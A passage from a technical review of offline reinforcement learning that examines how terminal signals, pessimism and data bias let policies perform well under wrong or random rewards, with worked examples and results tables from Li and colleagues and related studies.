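A log can mark the difference with a *terminal signal*, a flag on the last transition that means the episode really ended there. The flag changes the critic's training target. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give this rule for a transition with reward $r$ and next state $s'$:

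$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended the episode,}\\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit.}\end{cases}$$

A flagged ending therefore counts as entering an *absorbing state*, one that the program can never leave and where every reward is zero.

The flag makes a large difference to a pessimistic algorithm because it gives the future after the ending a known value of exactly zero. If the flag is missing, the algorithm has to assign a value to a state in which the log contains no action, and it can assign the floor value. So the algorithm can treat a flagged ending as surviving forever, even if the robot is lying on the ground.

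Pardo and colleagues showed how much the treatment of time limits matters in online training. They trained a hopper in episodes of only 200 steps. When the value estimates continued past the limit, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another experiment, they treated the limit as a real ending and gave the program the remaining time as an input. That hopper learned to throw itself forward and fall just before the end, when falling no longer reduced its total reward.

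### The alive bonus

At each step, Hopper's reward is an alive bonus of 1 plus the forward speed, minus a torque penalty. The penalty is at most 0.003 because none of the three torques can exceed 1. The reference expert earns about 3.2 points per step if it lasts all 1,000 steps, so the alive bonus makes up a little under a third of its return.

The bonus rewards standing only because a fall ends the episode, and the robot then stops receiving it. If every episode had the same length, adding 1 to each reward would raise every policy's return equally and leave their ranking unchanged. In D4RL's logs, the bonus is a constant. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, the current documentation of the task, notes that versions before the latest one gave the bonus on every step, even when the robot was already in a failed position.

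If the constant is negative, the effect reverses. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes one in which a program can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. The program should keep alternating if the reward for each step is +1 and leave at once if it is −1. So a value of zero after the ending is good or bad only relative to the rewards before it. In imitation learning, where the program has to infer the rewards, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) addresses the same problem by learning a reward for the absorbing state instead of fixing it at zero.

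By the same logic, when the log marks falls as terminal, the random rewards act as an alive bonus of half the usual size because they average 0.5.

### Why Li and colleagues deleted the falls

Li and colleagues deleted the terminal transitions for the wrong-reward runs on hopper and walker2d because marking a fall as terminal adds an absorbing state to the data. A robot could then stay within the data support by falling. Removing only the terminal flag would not have worked, because D4RL stores a placeholder instead of the real next state in these transitions.

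After the deletion, the recording ends one step before the fall. The last posture appears only as a next state, with no recorded action taken from it, so a sufficiently pessimistic critic can assign it the floor value. The table compares standing forever with falling after 20 steps, for $\gamma = 0.99$ and a floor of −200, counting only the alive bonus or the reward that replaces it.

| Reward | Standing forever | Falling, terminal kept | Falling, terminal deleted |
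|---|---|---|---|
| True (+1 per step) | 100 | 18 | −145 |
| Random (0.5 on average) | 50 | 9 | −154 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −164 |
| Negated (−1 per step) | −100 | −18 | −182 |

Under the negated reward, falling scores 82 points more than standing if the terminals are kept, but 82 points less if they are deleted. Deleting them also increases standing's advantage under the true reward, from 82 to 245 points.

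Li and colleagues report no runs that combine wrong rewards with intact terminals. Their finding that a hopper stays upright under a negated reward therefore applies to logs with the falls cut out, and judging by the arithmetic, it would probably not hold on the D4RL logs as published. Cutting out the falls also brings in some knowledge of the task, because whoever does it has to know that falling is bad, but this is far less than a reward function contains.

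### What the deletion did on its own

The original comparison changes two things at once, the rewards and the endings. To separate them, Li and colleagues also trained ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL with the true reward and the terminal transitions deleted, again tuning each algorithm's settings. They left out the Decision Transformer because it doesn't use terminal signals. Averaging their published scores over the ten hopper and walker2d logs gives this:

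| Algorithm | True reward, terminals kept | True reward, terminals deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 80 | 81 | 75 | 74 | 67 |
| PSPI | 82 | 82 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| IQL | 71 | 33 | 49 | 45 | 45 |
| CQL | 73 | 21 | 22 | 22 | 40 |

Deleting the terminals makes almost no difference to ATAC and PSPI on average, so their losses of 6 to 15 points come from the wrong rewards. IQL and CQL lose more than half their score from the deletion alone, and replacing the rewards as well doesn't lower their average any further. So when these two algorithms appear sensitive to wrong rewards on hopper and walker2d, they are mostly sensitive to the missing terminals. This doesn't make them robust to wrong rewards, because without terminals their scores are already too low to fall much further, even with the true reward.

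The averages hide a large effect on hopper-random, where the deletion explains much of ATAC's surprising gain over the true reward:

| ATAC on hopper-random | Score | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, terminals kept | 5.6 | 79 |
| True reward, terminals deleted | 18.8 | 567 |
| Zero | 22.6 | 714 |
| Random | 18.4 | 553 |
| Negated | 30.5 | 959 |

The middle three scores have standard errors of about 4 points, so zero and random rewards do about as well as the true reward once the endings match. Only the negated reward still has a clear lead. It may help here by discouraging forward lunges that gain speed but end in a fall.

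On hopper-medium, deleting the terminals raises ATAC's score with the true reward from 84.8 to 88.1. The wrong rewards gave scores of 91.5 to 94.0, so the deletion removes between a third and a half of their advantage. The negated reward's remaining lead is within the noise. Deleting terminals doesn't always help, since it lowers PSPI's score on the same log from 94.5 to 87.2. On hopper-medium-replay, ATAC still scores 99.4 with the true reward and no terminals, so the endings explain almost none of its losses there.

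### Why CQL and IQL need the terminals

Deleting terminal transitions can sharply lower CQL's score even when it removes very little data. Episodes in hopper-expert last 973 steps on average, and each has at most one terminal transition, so the deletion removed at most about 0.1% of the log. CQL's score still fell from 101.2 to 0.6. On walker2d-expert, nearly every episode runs the full 1,000 steps, so there was almost nothing to delete, and the score stayed at 108.3.

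Li and colleagues suggest that the *target network* becomes less stable without terminal signals. This network is a slowly updated copy of the critic that supplies the value of the next state during training. The explanation makes sense, because only transitions flagged as terminal have targets that don't depend on the critic's own estimates. Without them, only the discount factor corrects errors in those estimates. But this can't be the full explanation, because the halfcheetah logs have no terminal transitions, and both algorithms train well on most of them with the true reward.

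Where the recordings stop probably matters too. CQL's penalty lowers values only in states where the log contains an action, and IQL fits its state values only to such states. After the deletion, the log contains no action for the last posture before a fall, so the network extrapolates that posture's value from similar ones. If the estimate is high, leaning into a fall looks harmless. A halfcheetah recording stops in the middle of an ordinary run, and other recordings continue from similar states, so the estimate there should be about right. The adversarial critics of ATAC and PSPI can lower the value of the last posture before a fall, which would explain why these algorithms do better.

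### A flag for success in Meta-World

For the robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues made the opposite change by adding a terminal flag at success but not at a timeout. They treat a flagged success as having unbounded length and a failure as having bounded length, so the logs have a form of length bias.

With the true reward, which runs from −1 to 0 per step, an absorbing state worth zero is the best possible outcome. With the negated reward, which runs from 0 to 1, it is the worst return available within the data. The flag alone therefore doesn't make success attractive, and the algorithm has to consider the failures even worse. For Meta-World, Li and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.998$, which puts the floor in ATAC and PSPI at −1,000. An arm that fumbles for 500 steps and collects the maximum of 1 each time gets

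$$\frac{1-0.998^{500}}{0.002} - 0.998^{500}\times 1000 \approx 316 - 368 = -52 ,$$

if the critic gives the state at the timeout the floor value. Reaching the goal is worth at least 0, so it wins, but not by much. With a floor of −500, fumbling would be worth about +132.

This calculation also assumes that the arm can't keep fumbling within the data after step 500. The time limit isn't part of the arm's state, so an algorithm may be able to stitch recorded movements into an endless loop. Such a loop could be worth up to 500 under the negated reward, and no floor would help, because the arm would never leave the data. This may be one reason the results vary so much between tasks.

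In tasks with a fixed horizon, a one-step difference in episode length can be enough to separate success from failure. In their appendix, Li and colleagues propose cutting off failed attempts one step before the horizon, so that only successful ones reach the last step. They did this in the grid world, where an episode ended after 19 of the 20 steps if the agent had not reached the key by then. Without this cutoff, an agent that wandered for all 20 steps would survive as long as one that found the key.

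The original Meta-World environment has no terminal signal, and its episodes continue to step 500 whether or not the arm succeeds. Li and colleagues say that its data generally has no positive bias, because successes and failures are equally long. The robustness they found on these tasks therefore depends on their modified logs and may not hold for other Meta-World datasets.

### When recordings stop at success without a flag

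Stopping the recording at success without setting the terminal flag is worse than not stopping it at all. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. The true reward is +1 for placing the cup and 0 for everything else, the discount factor is 0.9, and the floor is −20. The recording stops as soon as the cup is on the shelf. The log also contains a loop in which the robot carries the cup around the room.

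The log contains no actions after the robot places the cup, so a pessimistic algorithm gives the resulting state the floor value. Placing the cup is then worth $1 + 0.9\times(-20) = -17$, while carrying it around forever is worth 0. The robot never puts the cup down, even though the reward is correct and the log may contain thousands of successful deliveries. A robot trained by behaviour cloning would still place the cup about as often as the robot in the log did.

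The next table gives the value of placing the cup, then the value of carrying it around. In the last row, carrying the cup no longer forms a loop, and the recordings of it break off after two steps.

| How the recordings end | True reward | Zero | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without a flag; carrying can continue forever | −17 / 0 | −18 / 0 | −19 / 0 |
| Success with a flag; carrying can continue forever | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
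| Success with a flag; carrying breaks off | 1 / −16.2 | 0 / −16.2 | −1 / −16.2 |

In the first row, the robot avoids success with every reward. In the second, its behavior depends on the reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the third, the robot places the cup with every reward, which is the pattern Li and colleagues tried to create in Meta-World. The first two rows have the same task and robot movements and differ only in the flag.

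A reward of more than 18 points for placing the cup could overcome the missing flag. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a floor of −200, the reward would have to exceed 198. A penalty of −1 for every step before success, a common way to make a robot finish quickly, wouldn't help. Carrying the cup forever would then be worth −10, and placing it at once would be worth at least −18.

This is an easy mistake to make. The Farama Foundation's sample code for evaluating a policy on Meta-World stops an episode as soon as the environment reports success and discards the environment's termination signals. That works for counting successes, but anyone who saved the transitions from that evaluation loop as training data without adding a flag would get a log like the one in the first row.

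## What the combined guarantee promises and where it stops

Pessimism gives a policy an incentive to stay within the data, and positive data bias makes staying there enough to do the task well. Li and colleagues combine the two in their main result, Theorem 2. If an algorithm is pessimistic enough and its data is positively biased for some class of rewards, training on any reward from that class gives a policy that is nearly optimal on the true reward and rarely leaves the data.

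In symbols, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies two bounds with high probability:

$$V^{\pi^*}_r(d_0)-V^{\hat\pi}_r(d_0)\ \le\ \epsilon+O(\iota),$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\big(\hat\pi\text{ has left the support by step }t\big)\ \le\ \iota,$$

where $\iota=\delta+\kappa(\delta)+o(1)$. The proof adds one step to Proposition 2, which already shows that the learned policy solves the constrained problem up to an error of $\iota$. The definition of positive data bias then limits how much true return any such policy can lose.

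### What the terms mean

The term $\epsilon$ comes from the data. It is the true return lost under the worst survival policy that still scores well, and neither more pessimism nor more recordings from the same source will reduce it.

The term $\iota$ has three parts. The allowance $\delta$ is the maximum expected cost the analysis allows for leaving the data, $\kappa(\delta)$ is the extra data reward a policy could earn by using this allowance, and $o(1)$ is the error from a finite log.

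The earlier 20-step example shows why $\kappa(\delta)$ matters. A policy that always takes the risky but well-rewarded action spends an expected 0.19 steps outside the data and gains 40 points. With $\delta=0.19$, $\iota$ is above 40, so the guarantee is empty. With $\delta=0.001$, a policy can take the risky action in only about one in 190 episodes, for an average gain of 0.21 points per episode, so $\iota$ is about 0.21 plus the sampling error.

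Zero rewards are the easiest case. No policy can gain data reward by leaving the data, so $\kappa(\delta)$ is zero. $\delta$ can then be as small as you like, which leaves only the sampling error.

The constant in the $O(\iota)$ term of the bound on the return can be large. In the proof for data from an optimal policy, it is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for hopper. An $\iota$ of 0.01 could then lower the return by 1.

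The bound on leaving the data is also weaker than it looks. Its left side equals the expected value of $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the first step outside the data. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\iota=0.01$, the bound allows a 1% chance of leaving immediately, but it also allows a policy that is certain to leave at step 459, and a hopper episode can last 1,000 steps. The version for fixed-length episodes is stronger because $\iota$ bounds the probability of leaving the data at any point in the episode.

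### What the theorem requires

The informal version of the theorem assumes that the data covers everything an optimal policy does. The formal version requires only a survival policy, with a finite density ratio for the best one. The bias condition then ensures that this policy is nearly optimal.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* uses a choice between slot machines to explain why covering one good option can be enough. An algorithm that picks the machine with the highest average may choose a bad one that paid out well by chance in a few recorded plays. If it picks the highest lower confidence bound instead, it loses at most the uncertainty about the best machine, so only that machine needs plenty of data. However, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high. In Theorem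 2, the value lost this way is part of $\epsilon$, which compares the learned policy with the best policy overall, whether or not the data cover it.

The algorithm must be pessimistic enough to be admissible for $R=K/\delta+2$, a level that ATAC's code doesn't generally reach with negated rewards. More pessimism also requires more data. In Li and colleagues' bounds for ATAC and PSPI, the sampling error is proportional to the largest value the critic can represent, which has to grow with $R$. The error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of transitions, so doubling $R$ requires eight times the data for the same error.

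Taken literally, these bounds are far too loose to explain the experiments. For a problem with 300 state-action pairs, $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=202$, ATAC's bound falls below one point of return only after more than $10^{21}$ transitions, even without the constants and logarithms. Li and colleagues note that they wanted to prove admissibility rather than find tight bounds, so this number is a poor guide to how much data ATAC needs. But it means the theorem can't predict what will happen on a dataset of a million steps.

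The guarantee depends mainly on the assumption of positive data bias, which must hold for every reward in the class. The theorem doesn't show how to check whether a particular dataset has this bias.

**Regularity.** The data rewards must lie between −1 and 1, and $\kappa(\delta)$ must shrink to zero with $\delta$. Li and colleagues' Lemma 2 shows that $\kappa(\delta)\le L\delta$ if some finite penalty $L$ per step outside the data is an optimal multiplier for the constrained problem. With finitely many states and actions, the problem is a linear program, so such a penalty always exists and a pessimism level of $L+2$ is enough for every $\delta$. In the 20-step example, $L$ is about 211.

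### From finite tables to robots

The proofs that the individual algorithms are admissible assume finitely many states and actions, and a critic that can represent every possible value function. They don't cover a neural network critic trained on Hopper, which has infinitely many states.

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) shows that some natural assumptions about the critic are too weak to guarantee learning from few samples. In its family of problems, the critic is one of only four candidate functions. These include the optimal value function, and applying the Bellman update to any of the four gives one of the four. The data covers the optimal policy well, with a density ratio of at most 2. Even so, the number of samples needed can grow with the square root of the number of states, up to a limit that depends on how close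 the best actions are in value. Part of the difficulty is that the learner must avoid two actions missing from the data, one of which has a reward of −2.

This result doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because the general proofs for ATAC and PSPI make stronger assumptions about the value functions of all policies, not just the optimal one. It does mean that extending the theorem to neural networks requires more than coverage and a good fit to the optimal values.

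The word "support" also becomes hard to apply in continuous spaces. If the log comes from a policy with Gaussian noise and the best survival policy picks one exact torque in each state, the chance that the log records that exact torque is zero, because the noise is continuous, and the density ratio is infinite. Li and colleagues describe an infinite ratio as a degenerate case that can occur in continuous spaces, but it is the normal case for deterministic policies and noisy logs. One could compare against a slightly noisy policy instead, but the result would then depend on the amount of noise and on how the critic generalises to nearby torques, neither of which is in the theorem.

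Finally, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores how hard it is to find a survival policy. Training can fail to find a good one even if one exists, as when PSPI did much worse on ten new seeds than on the two seeds used for tuning. The data, reward and settings were the same, so the theorem doesn't explain the difference.

### Is offline learning doubly robust?

Li and colleagues state in Corollary 1 that offline reinforcement learning can find a nearly optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data has a positive bias. They call this property *double robustness*, borrowing the name from a method by Dudík, Langford and Li that uses logged data to estimate how well a policy would perform.

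That estimator combines a model of the rewards with weights that correct for how often the log took each action. Suppose the model predicts an average reward of 5 for a policy whose true average is 7. The estimator adds the weighted average of the model's errors on the log to this prediction. If the weights are right, the correction is 2 and the estimate is 7. If the model is right, its errors average out to zero even with the wrong weights, so the estimate is still correct.

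Corollary 1 has the same either-or form, but the mechanism is different. A pessimistic algorithm looks for the best survival policy under whatever reward it has, without using the data's bias to correct that reward. This works if the reward ranks the survival policies correctly or if they are all good. A correct reward is a special case of positive data bias because, by Proposition 3, any data that covers an optimal policy has an infinite bias when the reward class contains only the true reward.

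The two kinds of robustness also differ when both parts are slightly wrong. If the estimator's weights are 10% too high in the example above, the correction is 2.2 and the final error is 0.2, the product of the two errors. Theorem 2 instead gives the smaller of two errors. If the reward is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, which can lose 2 points with $\gamma=0.99$, and the worst survival policy falls 5 points short, then $\epsilon$ is at most 2.

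This is still better than adding up the errors. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) studies logs in which only some transitions have reward labels. It splits the performance gap into a term fixed by the offline data and a term that depends on the labels, and concludes that labels should ideally reduce uncertainty about the states the optimal policy visits. For a log with a strong positive bias, such a bound probably overstates how much the labels matter, because a policy trained on that log can do well even if the reward is wrong.

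### Safety without a safety signal

Theorem 2's bound on leaving the data doesn't depend on the true reward or on positive data bias. Li and colleagues also use it in Corollary 2 to show that if the data contains only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within it, the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability, whatever the reward.

Most methods for safe offline learning instead use logs that mark which steps were unsafe, and they limit the total penalty for those steps. Li and colleagues argue that it is often more practical to intervene before anything unsafe happens and learn only from the safe data. Collecting medical data, for example, would then not require harming patients. If a log already contains unsafe states, one can filter them out.

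Li and colleagues tested filtering on 16 datasets from offline SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark for training simulated robots to collect reward while keeping a safety cost low. The datasets combine two robots (a point and a car), four tasks (button, circle, goal and push) and two difficulty levels. They deleted every transition with a non-zero cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest with the true reward.

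Each cell below gives the cost at the easier level, then at the harder level. A result counts as safe if its cost is at most 1, which corresponds to a total cost of 34.29 per episode.

| Task | ATAC | PSPI | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, button | 0.82 / 0.89 | 1.04 / 1.29 | 1.35 / 1.51 |
| Point, circle | 2.79 / 4.45 | 2.39 / 2.84 | 0.69 / 1.05 |
| Point, goal | 0.94 / 2.30 | 0.90 / 2.55 | 0.98 / 1.31 |
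| Point, push | 0.51 / 0.68 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.99 |
| Car, button | 1.25 / 1.22 | 1.11 / 1.04 | 1.60 / 1.58 |
| Car, circle | 5.51 / 5.96 | 5.92 / 5.99 | 1.73 / 2.53 |
| Car, goal | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 1.05 | 0.78 / 0.91 |
| Car, push | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.40 / 1.07 |

ATAC meets the limit on nine of the 16 datasets, PSPI on six and the baselines on seven. ATAC fails on all four circle datasets, both car-button datasets and the harder point-goal dataset. Its reward is also negative on the car-button datasets, so the policies learned there are neither safe nor useful.

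The baselines are strong. For each dataset, Li and colleagues chose the published algorithm with the highest reward among those that met the limit, or the one with the lowest cost if none did. These algorithms used the full data, including the unsafe parts, and most of them knew the cost target. Matching them with a standard algorithm and a simple filter is a good result, though Li and colleagues call it preliminary. ATAC and the baseline are both safe on six datasets, and the baseline earns more reward on four of them.

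A few different seeds could change ATAC's total of nine passes, though, because five of them have costs between 0.94 and 1.00. Li and colleagues tried four values of $\beta$ on three seeds, selected the result by the same rule as for the baselines, and ran no new seeds afterwards.

The experiment is also a loose test of the corollary. According to the corollary, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm with enough data should almost never enter an unsafe state, but the experiment's limit allows a good deal of unsafe behaviour. None of the policies came close to the corollary's standard, and even ATAC's best result, 0.51, is a total cost of about 17. Li and colleagues also left out behaviour cloning. Without a clone trained on the same filtered data, one can't tell how much of the safety comes from pessimism and how much from the filter. They used only the true reward, so the experiment doesn't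 test whether the policies stay safe with a wrong one.

Li and colleagues suspect that the circle datasets are simply hard, since the baselines also do poorly on them, but ATAC's costs there are 2.4 to 4.2 times as high as the baselines'. The filter may be part of the problem. An unsafe step in SafetyGymnasium doesn't end the episode as a fall does in hopper, so the filtered log can contain safe states on both sides of an unsafe region. A neural network may interpolate across the gap and assign the missing states ordinary values, where the theory requires very low ones.

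### When the data is biased against the user

The same incentive can work against the user even when the reward is right, as with the robot that never puts down its cup.

Li and colleagues warn that offline reinforcement learning can also pick up social biases, such as racial or gender bias, from its data, and that new reward labels can't easily remove them. In a hypothetical hospital log, doctors gave a treatment to 400 patients from one group but only four from another. The treatment is better than the usual care by 0.3 points for both groups. A count-based algorithm with a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$ subtracts 0.05 from the treatment's value for the first group and 0.5 for the second. If the usual care has so many records that its penalty is negligible, the algorithm recommends the treatment only to the first group, even though the rewards are correct and unbiased.

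A higher reward for treating the second group could overcome this penalty, but it would misstate the benefit. If the log contains no treated patients from that group, relabelling can't help, because there is no transition to relabel. Li and colleagues therefore encourage people who publish datasets to document how they collected and cleaned them, so users can judge whether a log is suitable for offline learning.

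A milder form of the problem can arise with personal preferences. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* suggests that goals such as keeping glucose in the target range are easier to teach because the controller that generated the data probably had the same goals. If a patient wants something else, the data would presumably make that preference harder to teach.

Recording new behaviour is a more reliable remedy than changing the rewards. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a study of factory scheduling, logs of random schedules gave better results than narrower logs with fewer alternative actions. The advantage shrank or reversed when the researchers removed either the complete trajectories or the reward's link to the real objective, so the broader logs still needed a reward that matched that objective.

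## Other cases of learning from uninformative rewards

Researchers have reported good results from zero, constant, random and incorrect rewards in several other settings, and these results look similar to those of Li and colleagues. A reward without information can't teach a task, so the information must come from somewhere else. In the cases below, it comes from a few correct labels, the rule that ends an episode, a later round of training, or what a model could already do. Pessimism plays a part in only some of these cases.

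### Zero rewards for unlabelled data

Robot logs often have rewards for only a small part of the data, because people have to add them by hand. In *COG*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2020) set the missing rewards to zero. They trained a simulated robot arm to put an object in a box, using two logs. One held 5,000 placing attempts that always started with the object in the gripper, with a reward of 1 for success. The other held 10,000 grasping attempts, none of which had rewards.

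In another test, the object lay in a tray, so the arm had to grasp it first. CQL succeeded 96% of the time when trained on both logs and never when trained on the labelled log alone. Behaviour cloning on both logs succeeded 2% of the time. In a harder task, the arm had to take an object out of a closed drawer, although the drawer was always open in the labelled log. The extra data raised CQL's success rate from 0% to 68%.

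This works because both logs include states where the object is held. These states have a high value in the labelled log, since a successful placement follows, and Bellman updates carry that value back to the grasping movements in the other log. The zero rewards in the grasping log are also correct, because nothing in that log completes the new task.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put zeros on data that had often earned more. (They assume that zero is the lowest possible reward.) Their justification is a trade-off between bias and sampling error. Wrong labels bias the learned policy, but the extra transitions give the algorithm a better picture of what each action does. In their bound, the cost of the bias is

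$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\beta}(s,a)-d^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\big(1-f(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a),$$

where $d^{\beta}$ and $d^{\pi}$ are the shares of time that the combined log and the learned policy spend at each state-action pair, and $f$ is the share of that pair's records with a correct label. If half the records of a pair carry a zero, its average reward falls by half.

Suppose a random 1% of a log has reward labels and the rest is assigned zero reward. Every average reward then shrinks to 1% of its true size, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For CQL's critic, this is equivalent to making the penalty weight 100 times larger, so the algorithm also becomes more pessimistic. The bias does harm when the labels are spread unevenly and the zeros fall on behaviour that the policy should have preferred.

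The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. It grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, while the bias grows only with $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, these factors are 10,000 and 100. Adding a lot of unlabelled data should therefore help most in long tasks with few labels.

Yu and colleagues tested this on hopper with 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones. These are the normalized scores:

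| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zeros on the rest | True rewards on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert | random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| expert | medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| expert | expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
| medium | random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| medium | expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| random | medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |
| random | expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

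The zeros clearly do harm in the fourth row, where the score drops by 19 points although true rewards would have raised it by 10. The score also drops in the second row, but true rewards do no better there, so the drop comes from the medium data rather than its labels. Yu and colleagues repaired most of the damage by keeping only the unlabelled transitions to which the critic gave high values, which raised the fourth-row score from 9.9 to 33.2.

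The last row is the closest to Li and colleagues' experiments. Only the transitions from a random policy have correct reward labels there, and every expert transition is given the lowest possible reward, so random movement is rewarded at least as highly as expert hopping. The learned policy still hops well, presumably because expert transitions outnumber the others by 100 to 1 and CQL stays close to common behaviour.

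In other tasks, the choice of labels matters much more. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. With only 10,000 labelled expert transitions, CQL scored 17.2 in the medium maze. Adding a large log with every reward set to zero raised the score to 82.7, and using the log's true rewards gave 83.1. Labelling the log with a reward model trained on the expert transitions gave 0. Yu and colleagues suspect that such models generalise poorly from so few labels, and they point out that a policy can exploit a reward model's overestimates, which zero labels never produce.

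In the tasks where they shared data between several goals, around 60% of the unlabelled data had succeeded, so many more of their zeros were wrong than in the work of Singh and colleagues, where most were correct.

Li and colleagues distinguish their own experiments from this work because it constructs a new reward for the missing labels, while they train on the wrong reward unchanged. A direct test would be to set the remaining correct labels to zero as well. In the box task, placing the object would then earn no more reward than any other recorded movement, so the arm's success rate should collapse. For the hopper with random labels and expert data, a large drop would be surprising, but Li and colleagues' own CQL runs can't settle this because they are missing terminals.

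### Rewards that are positive everywhere

Adversarial imitation learning trains a policy by trial and error to imitate an expert. A second network, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a given step came from the expert rather than the policy. The policy's reward is commonly $-\log(1-D)$, which is higher for steps that look more like the expert's. This reward is positive whatever the discriminator outputs, so a policy can collect more reward just by prolonging the episode.

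*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* describes a run that isolates this effect. The discriminator was untrained and output 0.5 for every step, so the reward was a constant 0.69. A hopper trained on this constant reached a return of around 1,000 on the true reward, about a third of the expert's and more than behaviour cloning achieved. A hopper that stood still for 1,000 steps would get roughly the same return from the alive bonus.

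The environment supplied the missing information by ending the episode when the robot falls, so the constant reward works like an alive bonus. With $\log D$, another common reward, the robot would receive $-0.69$ at every step and should learn to fall as quickly as possible.

Changing the sign of the constant therefore separates this effect from the survival instinct. The survival instinct kept Li and colleagues' hopper upright under a negated reward once they had deleted the falls from the log. Another test is to give every episode the same length. A constant reward then has no effect online, but a pessimistic algorithm still favors policies that avoid states its log doesn't cover.

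A positive reward can also ruin a task that the robot should finish quickly. In an example from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, an expert takes one step to a middle state and a second step to the goal. Suppose those steps earn 0.69 and 1.10, and stepping back from the middle to the start earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route is worth

$$0.69 + 0.99\times 1.10 \approx 1.78,$$

but going back once and repeating the first step is worth

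$$0.69 + 0 + 0.98\times 0.69 + 0.97\times 1.10 \approx 2.44 .$$

The policy does better by looping than by copying the expert. In simulated tasks where an arm had to reach or push a block as fast as possible, the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

The direction of the bias can differ between implementations of the same method. *DERAIL* compared three implementations of GAIL, a standard adversarial imitation method, on its two small tasks about ending an episode early. Two matched the expert when the episode should last as long as possible and did worse than a random policy when it should end at once. The third did the opposite. Someone who tested only one implementation on one task could have mistaken its bias for successful imitation.

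*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* proposes learning a separate reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of fixing that reward at zero, but this may not solve the whole problem. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that this method doesn't distinguish between kinds of ending. If an episode can end at the goal or in an accident, both endings lead to the same final state and get the same learned reward.

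### Random rewards as a source of varied behaviour

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Behavior Extraction via Random Intent Priors*, deliberately used random rewards. For offline logs without rewards, they generated up to 256 reward functions, each a neural network with random weights. They then trained a separate policy on each reward function with an ordinary offline algorithm, which produced a library of policies, most of them unrelated to any particular task.

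The true reward was introduced in a second, online phase, in which a new policy learned the real task by trial and error. At each step, the program could act on the new policy or on one from the library. It chose policy $i$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha\,Q(s,\pi_i(s)))$, where $Q$ is a critic trained on the true reward. This rule favors the useful policies in the library, so the others do little harm.

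Their random rewards also differ from those of Li and colleagues, who drew a new number for every transition. That noise averages out to about 0.5 wherever the data is dense, so it hardly favors one behavior over another. A random network assigns similar rewards to similar situations, so a policy can pursue them consistently. For example, one network might reward leaning forward and another bending the knee.

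On hopper-medium, Hu and colleagues found that the correlations between their random rewards and the true reward ranged from −0.57 to 0.57, and that a weighted sum of all 256 reproduced the true reward with an error of 1.6%. For independent noise, the correlation was near zero and the error was 40%. Among hundreds of consistent rewards, some will roughly match the true reward by chance, but identifying them requires the true reward.

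On the large AntMaze task, this method scored 83.3 after 500,000 online steps. A library of cloned policies scored 0, as did an online learner given the same log without rewards. That learner scored 94.8 when the log included true rewards from the start. The method therefore made up for most of the benefit lost by not having offline rewards, but it did not replace the rewards used in the online phase.

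Comparing this with the survival instinct would require testing the offline policies before the online phase and looking at their average, not only the best of them. Li and colleagues report average scores over runs with a wrong reward, whereas Hu and colleagues need only a few good policies among many. Hu and colleagues did compare the spread of returns in the log and the library, using entropy, which is higher when returns are more varied. On hopper-medium, entropy was 0.71 in the log and 2.45 in the library, so different random rewards led to quite different behaviour. On walker2d-expert, it was 2.43 in the log and 0.41 in the library.

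The walker2d-expert result is expected from data with a strong positive bias, because almost any reward leads to the same good walking. The hopper-medium result fits Li and colleagues' explanation less well, since it suggests that policies of very different quality can be learned from this dataset. But Hu and colleagues used TD3+BC, a form of behaviour regularisation, and their weaker policies may have fallen over where ATAC or PSPI would have stayed upright.

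They also trained policies with the reward for every transition set to the log's average, which is much closer to Li and colleagues' zero reward. These policies were also useful in the online phase, and some were nearly optimal, but the varied library did better.

### Language models with random rewards

The best-known recent case is from language models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model answers mathematics problems and a program rewards the correct answers. The paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and replaced the correct rewards with several others. The table shows how much each reward raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

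| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer | 29.1 |
| 1 for matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| 1 at random, half of the time | 21.4 |
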